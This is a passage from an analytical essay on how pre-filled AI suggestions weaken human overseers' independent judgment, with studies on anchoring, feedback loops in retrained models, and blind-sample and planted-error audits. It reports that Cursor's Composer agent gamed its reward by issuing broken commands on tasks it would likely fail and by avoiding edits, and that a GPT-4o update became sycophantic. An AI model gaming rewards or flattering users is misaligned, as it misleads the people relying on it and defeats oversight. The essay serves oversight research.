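Those revisions allow an estimate of s. The eight radiologists changed 47 flagged findings from absent to present, about 4% of the flagged findings they judged, so they had originally agreed with about 61%. Compared with that baseline, s was about 0.74 when the flags were visible from the start and 0.90 in the final answers of those who first answered without seeing the flags. Both estimates are rough because there were so few radiologists.

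Radiologists who answered first took no longer than the other group, with both averaging about 190 seconds per image, but they found the AI less useful. They also gained less from it when it was right. On findings where experts usually agree, they were correct 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96% for the other group, and 66% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 62%.

The experiment also preset every finding to "no" in both groups, and only about 7% of the possible findings were present. A radiologist who overlooked a finding therefore recorded the same "no" as one who had ruled it out. Because of this default, even the answers radiologists gave before the AI's flags appeared were not fully unaided.

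Fogliato and colleagues review earlier experiments with members of the public. One found a marginal gain in accuracy from answering first, and another found no difference. Answering first seems to help, but how much varies from task to task.

### Making people wait

Friction is a deliberate delay or extra step before someone can accept an answer. A delay before the suggestion appears, as in the 30-second design, gives people time to form their own view. If the delay comes after the suggestion, they spend it looking at the suggested answer.

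Rastogi and colleagues, in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), tested making people wait after they saw an AI's suggestion. They trained 47 people to predict whether a student would pass a course, then showed them an AI's prediction for each new student. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants disagreed with these errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

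A second experiment, with 479 people, gave some participants 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. One group also learned whether the confidence was low or high. The question had only two answers, so everyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the right answer, and accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong gives s directly.

| Group | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong | s |
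|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% | 1 |
| AI, about 18 seconds for every case | 36.4% | 0.59 |
| AI, 25 seconds when it was unsure | 37.5% | 0.61 |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 43.8% | 0.71 |

More time made almost no difference unless people also learned how confident the AI was. Nobody saw the confidence label without the varied timing, so the label may have caused most of the difference. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the one with no AI.

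People who had more time only when the AI was unsure agreed with its confident predictions less often than the other groups did. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the long pauses made the AI seem less reliable than it was. Telling people how confident the AI was reduced this problem.

Rastogi and colleagues studied how to divide limited time among many decisions, which counterfactual oversight doesn't require. The longest period they tested was 25 seconds, so their results are also weak evidence of how a bookkeeper would use 20 minutes. If the delay comes after the suggestion, the bookkeeper can see €4,800 on the screen throughout, so the delay slows the answer without making it independent of the suggestion.

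### Evidence without a verdict

An evidence-only display helps people judge hard cases without recommending an answer.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared ordinary AI recommendations with a display that let people explore the evidence and its uncertainty without seeing a recommendation. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group used this display, one worked without AI, and one saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time. Two other groups saw a recommendation with either an explanation or tools for exploring other interpretations.

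Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller therefore used signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish real themes from false ones from how readily they say yes. If H is the share of real themes that people accept and F the share of false ones, then

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and criterion c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)],

where Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A lower c means that people need less evidence before they say yes.

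An AI recommendation lowered c by 0.19 compared with no AI, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. If d′ were 1 and c started at 1.16, the baseline in the study's statistical model, people would accept 25% of real themes and 5% of false ones. Lowering c by 0.19 would raise these rates to 32% and 7%, and lowering it by 0.34 would raise them to 37% and 9%.

The tools for exploring other interpretations did not help people who also saw a recommendation, whose c still fell by 0.21. People who knew more about the task distinguished the themes better, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on c.

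With evidence alone, c fell by 0.09, a change not significantly different from zero. Benk and Miller conclude that this display kept people's standards about where they would have been without AI. But the margin of error runs from a drop of about 0.21 to a slight rise, so the experiment can't rule out a shift as large as the one a recommendation caused.

People took 48.5 seconds per decision with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. The extra 19.6 seconds would be a heavy burden for somebody reviewing thousands of payments a day. For the 100 consultations a month in the earlier example, it adds about 33 minutes.

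*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested evidence displays on a task closer to overseeing AI. People checked for factual errors in 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of several people 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

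Jain and colleagues tried ten ways of helping people with those 280 sentences. Showing people the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict made them rely on the AI too much. Search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The evidence seems to have removed mistaken disagreements with the AI but not sound ones.

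As people gained practice, evidence alone stopped helping, and the displays that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. A bookkeeper who has learned to check deliveries may therefore do best with just the documents.

Evidence that the assistant selects can also push the bookkeeper towards an answer. If the assistant has overlooked the delivery note, it will propose €4,800 and leave the note out of its evidence. The bookkeeper doesn't see the proposed figure, but she has little reason to write a different one. She should always have the complete documents, and a separate program should select the highlights if possible.

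Jain and colleagues sent people the cases the AI was unsure about, but Christiano's guarantee requires cases to be drawn at random. A company can still use Jain and colleagues' display for randomly drawn cases, although it was tested on difficult ones.

### Careless answers, habit and dislike

Forcing people to choose may produce careless answers when they have no view. Carroll and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the savings rates of employees who had to decide by a deadline with the rates others had reached after 30 months. The averages were similar after adjusting for age, sex, pay and marital status. The rates of those who had to decide also varied about 13% less around what these characteristics predicted, so the deadline had not made people choose at random. But Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that less variation could also mean these employees paid less attention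 to their own circumstances.

Savings rates are a favourable test of designs that ask for more judgment, because many people have some idea of how much they can afford to save. Carroll and colleagues recommend a default for choosing investments, which many employees know little about. That advice does not suit human-anchored AI, because when the overseer has no view, a default returns the predictor's own answer to it. It is better to let her answer "I can't tell" and record the case as unanswered. Jain and colleagues gave their participants a similar option.

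Even on a blank form, careless answers may tend to match the assistant's prediction. If the bookkeeper is in a hurry, she will probably copy the €4,800 total from the invoice, and the assistant may have taken the same shortcut. Active choice removes the assistant's influence on her answer, but it doesn't ensure that she checks the delivery note.

Another objection is that people learn to click through extra steps without thinking. The labelling experiments showed that people can add a required approval mark or type a correction without giving the case any more thought. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start. But responses to the six medical alerts showed no general decline, so people may not always form this habit. It should develop more slowly in an overseer who sees a few forms a day than in a programmer who sees dozens of prompts an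 hour. A blank form is also harder to complete by habit, because the answer changes from case to case.

Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. But on a five-point scale, people's average rating of their wish to use the system frequently was only slightly lower for the forcing designs (3.62) than for the simpler ones (3.78), and the difference could be due to chance. The rating was clearly lower with no AI (3.13), so dislike is a more serious problem for a blank form.

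The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into two halves by how much they enjoyed demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing designs helped both halves find the right ingredient, but only the half that enjoyed such thinking became clearly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best substitute. That was also the half that liked the forcing designs less than the simpler ones.

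Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they would make the most difference. Counterfactual oversight already consults people on only a small share of cases, so it can use a demanding form each time it consults them. The company also pays its overseers to judge and doesn't have to attract them as customers. But their dislike of the form still matters, because a bookkeeper who hates the blank form may look up another assistant's figure in a different window.

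### Ranking the designs

Christiano's scheme can work with slow answers, and it gains little from a better final decision, because the overseer's answer doesn't decide the payment. The ranking below therefore depends mainly on how close each design's answers come to unaided ones.

| Rank | Design | What the predictor learns from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blank form with the full documents and an "I can't tell" option | An unaided answer | Some cases are too hard without help |
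| 2 | The same, with selected evidence but no verdict | An answer without a suggestion in view | The selection may repeat the assistant's mistakes |
| 3 | Answer first, suggestion second | The first answer | Earlier suggestions may influence later first answers |
| 4 | Suggestion on request | Unaided answers, but only from those who don't ask | These probably come from easier cases |
| 5 | Suggestion after a wait | An answer given with the suggestion in view | People may simply wait for it |
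| 6 | Suggestion at once, with extra time and the AI's confidence | An answer given with the suggestion in view | The figure is visible throughout |
| 7 | Required choice with wording that favours the assistant | An answer the designer has steered | No default in the record reveals the pressure |

The top three are close. Selected evidence deserves first place when it is the only way to get a considered judgment from the bookkeeper, as it may be for a long contract in a language she reads poorly. For an invoice she can check herself, it adds a risk without much benefit.

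Answering first ranks below the blank form because the bookkeeper sees the assistant's answer after giving each of her own, and may gradually start to answer later cases the same way it does. Schulz and colleagues found slight signs of this among medical specialists. She might also take less care over her first answer if she expects the assistant's to correct it. But seeing the assistant's answer can also alert her to her own mistakes. A company could keep that benefit and reduce the risk by showing her the assistant's answers in occasional batches, after she has submitted all her own.

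The order of ranks 4 to 6 is less certain. Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference between showing a suggestion on request and showing it after a wait, and none of these trials directly compared a wait before the suggestion with a wait after it. If a company insists on showing the suggestion before the overseer answers, it should at least hide the suggestion in a random share of cases (the blind samples described in a later section) to measure how much judgment its design preserves.

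## Evidence on models retrained on accepted answers

A pre-filled form changes the bookkeeper's answers, and the company then acts on the output of a model trained on them. How much worse that model gets also depends on how the company retrains it, which old records it keeps and what kind of model it uses. Researchers have studied this mostly in simulations, where they can check each new model against known right answers, which a company that has only accepted answers can't do.

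### Wrong predictions that become labels

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die. They used records of about 31,000 stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Their scenario is the self-fulfilling prediction described earlier, in which a doctor gives only palliative care to a patient who the model wrongly predicts will die, and the patient dies.

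If the model predicts death for a new patient who would have survived, the simulation records a death with probability γ, which represents the doctor's trust in the model. Otherwise it records the true outcome. The model then learns from the new records, and the researchers reset the cut-off for "high risk" so that the false positive rate (the share of survivors whom the model wrongly flags), as measured in the records, returns to a chosen level.

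Trust has the same role as the acceptance offset δ, except that it applies only to wrong predictions of death. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will survive, the patient gets treatment and dies anyway, so the recorded outcome shows that the prediction was wrong.

A simplified calculation shows why the error grows. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will die whatever the doctors do, and that the model wrongly flags 20% of the other 900, which is 180 people. If doctors fully trust the model, the hospital records 280 deaths, and the model's mistakes account for 64% of them. The records contain no false positives, because everyone the model flagged has died. To bring the recorded false positive rate back to 20%, the hospital has to set a cut-off that also flags 144 of the 720 recorded survivors. For the next patients, that cut-off gives an actual false positive rate of 36%.

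If the model keeps ranking patients in the same order and the hospital sets the cut-off using only the latest batch, each update changes a true rate of f to 0.2 + 0.8γf.

| Trust γ | True false positive rate after one update | Rate at which it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 31% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 71% |
| 1 | 36% | 100% |

The hospital's records show a rate of 20% in every row.

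The full simulations are more complicated but showed the same pattern. With full trust, the false positive rate kept rising as the model was updated, and lower trust slowed the rise considerably. Adam and colleagues also tried lowering trust as the model's errors on the original, clean records rose. This helped with one type of model but not with another, whose errors no longer showed up in those records.

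The same drift could occur with invoices if the bookkeeper skims proposals to pay in full but examines every proposal to withhold money. Wrong full payments would then enter the record but wrong deductions would not, and the assistant would gradually stop proposing deductions. If she skims both kinds of proposal equally, both kinds of mistake can enter the record, as in the lock-in condition.

In one simulation with 50 updates, the model's false positive rate kept rising, but AUC, a common measure of such models, did not reveal the problem. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who dies above a randomly chosen one who survives. It stayed stable because the model still ranked patients about as well as before, even though it flagged too many of them.

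The false positive rate grew most slowly when the model learned from all the records collected so far, including those from before its deployment. Learning from the past year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it because it adapts quickly to changes in a hospital. For pre-filled amounts, however, keeping old answers slowed the recovery because those answers already contained the assistant's error, while the hospital's oldest records predate the model. A company should therefore keep any answers its bookkeepers gave before the assistant started to fill in the form.

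### Which remedies helped

In a follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) mostly assumed the worst case, in which every wrong prediction of death becomes a recorded death. When the model started with a false positive rate of 20%, large neural networks deteriorated much faster than a simple statistical model, because they can memorise false labels. Standard methods of preventing memorisation slowed the decline substantially. At a starting rate of 10%, network size made no clear difference.

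In one comparison, simulated reviewers kept about half of a model's mistakes out of the labels. That model had a 20% false positive rate but deteriorated less than a model with a 10% rate whose mistakes all reached the labels. About the same number of false labels entered the first update in both cases, but the reviewers caught mistakes of every kind at random, while the model with the 10% rate avoided only borderline ones. Real reviewers are less useful than the simulated ones because they tend to miss the mistakes that are hardest to see.

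The false labels were hard to find afterwards. The 2022 paper tested three ways of flagging suspicious records in data on people's incomes and credit risks. All three found randomly scattered errors in the income data but had more trouble with errors that came from the model. In the credit data, none did better than chance at finding the model's errors. This makes sense because a label that copies a model's prediction won't stand out when checked against that model.

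Discarding every new record for which the model had predicted death was the crudest remedy in both papers, and the most effective. For the bookkeeper, this would mean discarding every case in which the assistant proposed full payment. The predictor would then lose the cases it most needs to learn from, where she caught broken crates that it had missed.

An easier remedy is to adjust the model's estimates during training. If f is its estimated probability of death and α its known false positive rate, the training compares the recorded labels with α + (1 − α)f instead of f, so that f remains an estimate of the true probability. This is the acceptance formula with α in place of δ. The adjustment worked fairly well on the hospital records and less well on the income data. Like the correction for image labels, it requires knowing the offset.

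Adam and colleagues also suggest asking clinicians for their opinion just before and just after they see a prediction, for a random fraction of patients.

### A limit on how far bias can grow

Retraining on a model's own labels doesn't always lead to runaway error. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied a model that repeatedly learns from a growing dataset. Each round adds some examples that people labelled and some that the latest model labelled. Taori and Hashimoto tracked a bias, such as the share of healthcare workers in photographs whom the model labels as nurses.

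Their main theorem limits how far the model's bias can move from that of the original human labels, however many rounds of training there are. The limit is the amount by which a single round exaggerates the bias already in the data, divided by the human share of the new labels. If people supply half of the new labels, the limit is twice the exaggeration of a single round, and if they supply a fifth, it is five times. The theorem assumes that more data doesn't make the exaggeration worse and that the mix of cases stays the same.

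In the simple model, the human share with a pre-filled form equals the surviving judgment, s. An s of 0.5 therefore doubles the possible exaggeration, and an s of 0.14, the value for Anthropic's testers, would multiply it by about seven.

The limit is useful only if a single round causes little exaggeration. Suppose two thirds of the people in a set of photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely label calls everyone a nurse, which raises the share labeled as nurses from 67% to 100% in one round. A model that chooses labels at random in the right proportions keeps the share at 67%. The predictor in the lock-in example also takes the most common answer as its default, so the theorem's limit is of little use there.

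Taori and Hashimoto tested this on images of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs. They started with 50,000 labelled images and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share of images the model called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. The models also became more accurate overall, because the additional data helped more than the false labels hurt. A company that tracked only accuracy would not notice the growing bias.

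The initial exaggeration was larger in a second set of images, which showed people in activities such as cooking. The experiment followed the activities in which 60% to 80% of the labels were female. On average, 70% of the labels in these activities were female, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that figure rose to 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new images and 95% when it labelled half. Most of the distortion appeared before the model had learned from any of its own labels. In activities with mostly male labels, the predictions drifted toward "male".

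A similar contrast appeared in text generation. GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences and was then retrained on data that was 80% its own completions. When it searched for the most probable text, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. When it sampled words at random, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

A bill-paying assistant could apply this lesson by sometimes pre-filling a less likely amount. But it would then be deliberately showing the bookkeeper worse suggestions, and Adam and colleagues doubted that doctors would trust a model that gave different advice for similar patients. A blank form raises the human share without either problem.

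In these experiments, the researchers set the share of human labels, and people produced those labels without help from the model, so nobody had to decide whether to accept a suggestion. In practice, the human share would vary from case to case, and even the answers people thought about might lean towards the model's.

### A hospital warning system that changes outcomes

CHARTwatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, has monitored patients on the hospital's medical wards since October 2020 and alerted staff to those at high risk of unexpected death or transfer to intensive care. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2024) reported that unexpected deaths fell by 26% after the hospital introduced it.

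Success of this kind also distorts the records, but in a different way from an accepted default:

| | Copied label | Averted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The bookkeeper accepts a wrong €4,800 | Doctors act on a correct warning, and the patient recovers |
| What the record suggests | The assistant was right | The warning was a false alarm |
| What the next model learns | To repeat its mistake | To stop warning about such patients |

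In a third case, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, so the patient receives palliative care and dies. The prediction changed the outcome, as with CHARTwatch, but here the change makes the model look right. The simulation therefore treats this case exactly like a copied label.

Retraining on averted outcomes can also make a model alternate between giving and withholding warnings. If it stops warning about some patients, they miss early treatment, and retraining on their deaths may make it start again. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that repeated updating can end in a lasting oscillation between two values, or at a score that predicts its own effect.

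The damage can also spread to other models. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions. If a model helps doctors prevent sepsis, it also prevents deaths that would have followed, so a later model trained to predict death learns from records affected by the first model's use. The researchers recommend tracking which patients a model's predictions have affected.

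Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimated how much this matters for CHARTwatch. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34, so they were not approving every alert automatically. Clinicians who agreed with an alert were more likely to act on it.

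That link doesn't prove that the alert caused the action, because a clinician might have chosen the same treatment without the model (*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, 2026).

The team then retrained models under a range of assumptions about how often an alert saves a patient. This part was partly simulated, although the 100 alerts helped to set the assumptions. In the most realistic version, the system identifies 70 of every 100 patients who would otherwise deteriorate, and alerts save 10% of those 70. The seven saved patients then enter the records as false alarms. AUC changed by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the changes added up over time.

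The 26% fall in unexpected deaths suggests a larger effect. If alerts had caused the whole fall and identified 70% of the patients at risk, they would have saved about 37% of the patients they identified. The two figures need not conflict, because CHARTwatch also predicts transfers to intensive care, and other improvements may have reduced deaths. But if the true rate is closer to 37%, the records are also more distorted than in the most realistic version.

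Colacci and colleagues found that leaving out patients who had an alert but no bad outcome might help. A hospital can identify these patients because it logs every alert. Copied labels are harder to identify because the entry is the same whether a reviewer just accepted the default or considered the case and agreed.

Copied labels are the main concern for counterfactual oversight. The bookkeeper has to say what the company owes, and paying the invoice doesn't change that. The hospital result therefore offers little reassurance about pre-filled forms. The hospital system's alerts may change few outcomes, whereas in many of the experiments with suggested answers, a third or more of the disagreement disappeared.

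### Products that learn from acceptance

Some companies already train models on what users accept. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the programmer's next change and inserts it when they press the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes how the company used these key presses for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, and collecting data on each new version took only 1.5 to 2 hours.

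In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability a, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75a − 0.25(1 − a) = a − 0.25.

The model should therefore show a suggestion only when the predicted chance that users will accept it is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. The improvement was that users saw many fewer suggestions they didn't want.

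This filter would weaken if users accepted a share δ of suggestions without a proper look. The acceptance formula then gives a = δ + (1 − δ)p, where p is the share they would accept after a proper look. At δ = 0.2, the model gains from showing any suggestion with p above about 6%. When δ is above 0.25, it gains even from showing suggestions that no attentive user would accept.

Tab has some protection against this, because a programmer has to press a key to accept a suggestion. Ignoring the suggestion counts against it, unlike with a pre-filled form, where the assistant's answer stays in place. But the reverse mistake is also possible. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Tab that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit, so stopping to answer the phone can count as rejecting the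 suggestion.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a version retrained on users' responses as often as every five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. An edit that stays is better evidence of quality than a click, since programmers often discover bad code when they run it. But code that nobody has checked also stays, so the increase could come from better edits or from less careful users.

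Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

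Discarding doubtful training examples helped in the hospital simulations. The researchers used the model's predictions to choose which records to drop, but the model earned no reward for getting a record dropped. However, a model that earns rewards for its actions may learn to produce the examples that the company discards.

The company argues that cheating is harder with real users, because they are trying to get something done and will object if the agent fails them. This argument is good when users notice the fault, such as when an agent keeps asking questions. It is much weaker for a wrong payment that looks right, because the bookkeeper who approves it sees no reason to object.

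### When users' approval led to flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It noted that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

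This was an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. The published account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. ChatGPT also didn't show users a default answer, but the episode does show how a model can get worse as users' approval of it rises.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. Users' approval couldn't reveal a fault that users approved of. Similarly, a predictor scored against accepted defaults will look accurate even when those defaults are wrong.

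Each of these products relies on a different trace of what users do:

| Signal or test measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing Tab | The user took the suggestion | Whether the user read it, and what they would have written |
| No key press within ten seconds | The user did not take it in time | Whether the user disliked it or was busy |
| An edit that stays in the code | Nobody removed it | Whether anybody checked it |
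| A dissatisfied reply | The user noticed a problem and complained | Problems that nobody noticed |
| Thumbs up or down | The reaction of users who chose to give one | Whether the answer was right, and what everyone else thought |

None of these traces contains an unaided answer. The companies can still learn a lot from them, because a coding tool has to be useful and people's reactions are evidence of whether it is. But counterfactual oversight requires knowing what the overseer would have said, and acceptance is only partial evidence of that.

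### How the question changes the preference

Developers also train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs, a reward model learns from these comparisons which behaviour people prefer, and the main model then learns to earn a high reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether the design of the comparison affects people's answers.

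The examples come from a simple driving game. A vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One short drive might have earned more points so far, while another involves better decisions that set up a better result. Which drive people prefer depends on whether they judge by the points so far or by the quality of the decisions. An RLHF method has to be built on an assumption about which way people judge, and if that assumption is wrong, the method can produce a wrong estimate of what they want.

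The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one kind of judgment. They displayed the relevant number for each drive, trained people to apply a particular standard, or changed only the wording of the question. The display and the training both brought answers close to the intended standard, whichever it was. Wording had a weaker effect, which was statistically significant for some standards and settings but not for others. In a follow-up, people learned a standard in one setting and then had to apply it in a new one. People who had learned one of the standards did not follow it in the new setting, possibly because the task had tired them.

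The rules of the game stayed the same throughout, so what counted as a good result did not change, only how people turned it into a preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted people's answers to match what the learning method assumes, so that the reward model would come closer to what people value. But a company could use the same techniques to bring answers closer to whatever its model already predicts.

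They also cite research in which people changed their answers because they believed an AI would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. A bookkeeper who knows that her answer will train the assistant might, for example, reject a small overpayment she would normally let pass in order to make the assistant stricter, and a blank form wouldn't prevent that.

### The missing experiment

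These studies cover different parts of the path from a default to a retrained model. The simulations retrain models but rely on assumptions about how people respond. The hospital study observed clinicians, but its retraining relied on assumed rates, and it concerned changed outcomes. Cursor and OpenAI trained models on real responses but had no comparison group that answered unaided. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to covering the whole path because they varied the form and studied the preferences a reward model learns from, but they did not prefill an answer.

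None of these studies randomly shows or hides a default, trains separate models on the two sets of answers, and tests both models against other people's unaided judgments. The claim that pre-filled answers make a predictor worse therefore rests on combining experiments in which suggestions changed people's answers with simulations in which models learned from their own mistakes. Both kinds of evidence are fairly strong, but the size of the combined effect is uncertain.

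Part of the missing experiment could use existing data. Some of the labelling studies collected answers to the same material with and without suggestions, so a researcher could train one model on each set and score both on held-out unaided answers. This would measure only one round of retraining. A second round would need new participants, because each retrained model would fill in different defaults.

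## Measuring how much judgment survives

A company can find out how a default affects its own overseers without retraining any models. It shows the default in most of the consulted cases and hides it in the rest, a randomly chosen blind sample. Apart from chance, the two groups then differ only in what the overseer sees. The company must also store the hidden predictions to check how often the overseers' own answers match them.

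### A blind sample worked through

Suppose a company sends 1,000 payments to its overseers and hides the assistant's answer in 200 of them.

| | Default hidden | Default shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 800 |
| Overseer's answer matches the assistant's | 160 (80%) | 736 (92%) |
| Overseer's answer differs | 40 (20%) | 64 (8%) |

Surviving judgment s is therefore 0.08/0.20 = 0.40, and the acceptance offset δ is 0.60. Without a default, the overseers would have disagreed with about 160 of the 800 answers. They recorded 64 disagreements, so about 96 are missing. A manager who saw only the 92% agreement rate might think the assistant was wrong about one payment in 12, when the overseers' own judgment differs from its answer on one in five.

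The usual approximation for the standard error of a ratio gives

0.40 × √(0.92/64 + 0.80/40) = 0.074,

so the 95% interval for s runs from about 0.25 to 0.55. It would be wider if a handful of overseers had answered all the cases, because each person's habits would then affect many answers. The most precise split would hide the default in about 370 cases, but this would only reduce the margin of error from 0.145 to 0.134.

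Collecting more cases helps more, but it takes time. At the 100 consultations a month in the earlier example, 1,000 cases take ten months. After one month, the company would have 20 blind cases and a margin of error of about 0.46, which is too wide to be useful.

When the answer is an amount, the company should count disagreements and also compare the average size of the corrections with and without the default. If the default anchors a reviewer, who then corrects it only halfway, the count still records a full disagreement.

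The bookkeeper can tell when a form is blind because the box is empty. If this makes her more careful, the comparison still works, because the predictor should learn her careful, unaided answer. It is a bigger problem if she has got used to pre-filled forms and copies the invoice total into the empty box, because s will then look higher than it is.

### What a default costs

Once the company knows δ, it can recover the unaided rate of agreement from the answers given with the default in view: (0.92 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.80. But dividing by 0.40 also multiplies the sampling error by 2.5. If a is the recorded agreement and p the unaided agreement, the number of such answers needed to match the precision of one blind answer is

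a/(s × p) = 0.92/(0.40 × 0.80) ≈ 2.9.

Even with δ known exactly, a default therefore pays only if it makes answering about three times as fast. The required speed-up depends heavily on s:

| Surviving judgment s (with p = 80%) | Answers with the default shown that equal one blind answer |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 12 |

In the earlier study of surveillance clips, suggestions cut the average time by 23%, making people 1.3 times as fast. At this level of agreement, that speedup would be worthwhile only if s were about 0.8 or higher.

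Skipping cases can never save enough time by itself. If overseers skip 60% of the cases and skipping takes no time, they work 2.5 times as fast, a gain of 1/s. The loss is 1/s multiplied by a/p, which is larger than the gain whenever anyone accepts a default they would have rejected, because a is then greater than p. The default therefore also has to speed up the cases that overseers do judge. If a judgment takes 20 minutes and a careless approval takes five seconds, the default would have to cut judgment time to about 17 minutes.

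In practice the company has to estimate δ from the blind sample, so the 800 other answers add nothing to its estimate of overall agreement. If it calculates δ from the 80% found in the blind cases and uses that δ to correct the 92%, it gets 80% again.

The company can use those answers by applying the overall δ to one kind of invoice. Suppose the assistant's default for broken goods is "no, don't withhold payment", and overseers record "no" 70% of the time. With δ = 0.60, the corrected rate is 25%, so the default is probably wrong. With δ = 0.45, the low end of its interval, the corrected rate would be 45%, still below half. At the high end, it would be negative, which is impossible, so the correction is rough. It is also valid only if overseers accept defaults about broken goods as readily as other defaults.

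### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

Blind samples do not show whether the missing disagreements were sound or mistaken. Planted errors avoid this problem because the company knows that the default is wrong. If nobody would have given the planted answer unaided, s for these errors is the share that overseers catch. Catching 20 out of 50 gives an s of 0.40 with a margin of error of about 0.14, which is roughly as precise as the whole 1,000-case comparison. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands used this method.

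Airports routinely use planted errors. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the security screener should report it. The screener then learns that the threat was fictitious. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images on average. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

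Fifty-one screeners rated the realism of a sample of 600 projected images. Their ratings imply that 34% of the airport's projected images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto bags. Screeners may therefore catch some images because they look fake. But even if they caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall.

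The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks each screener's results monthly and keeps the pass mark secret, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency. The TSA also ran about 6,500 covert tests a year in which role players carried prohibited items through checkpoints. These tests used real objects, so screeners couldn't pass them by spotting a badly projected image.

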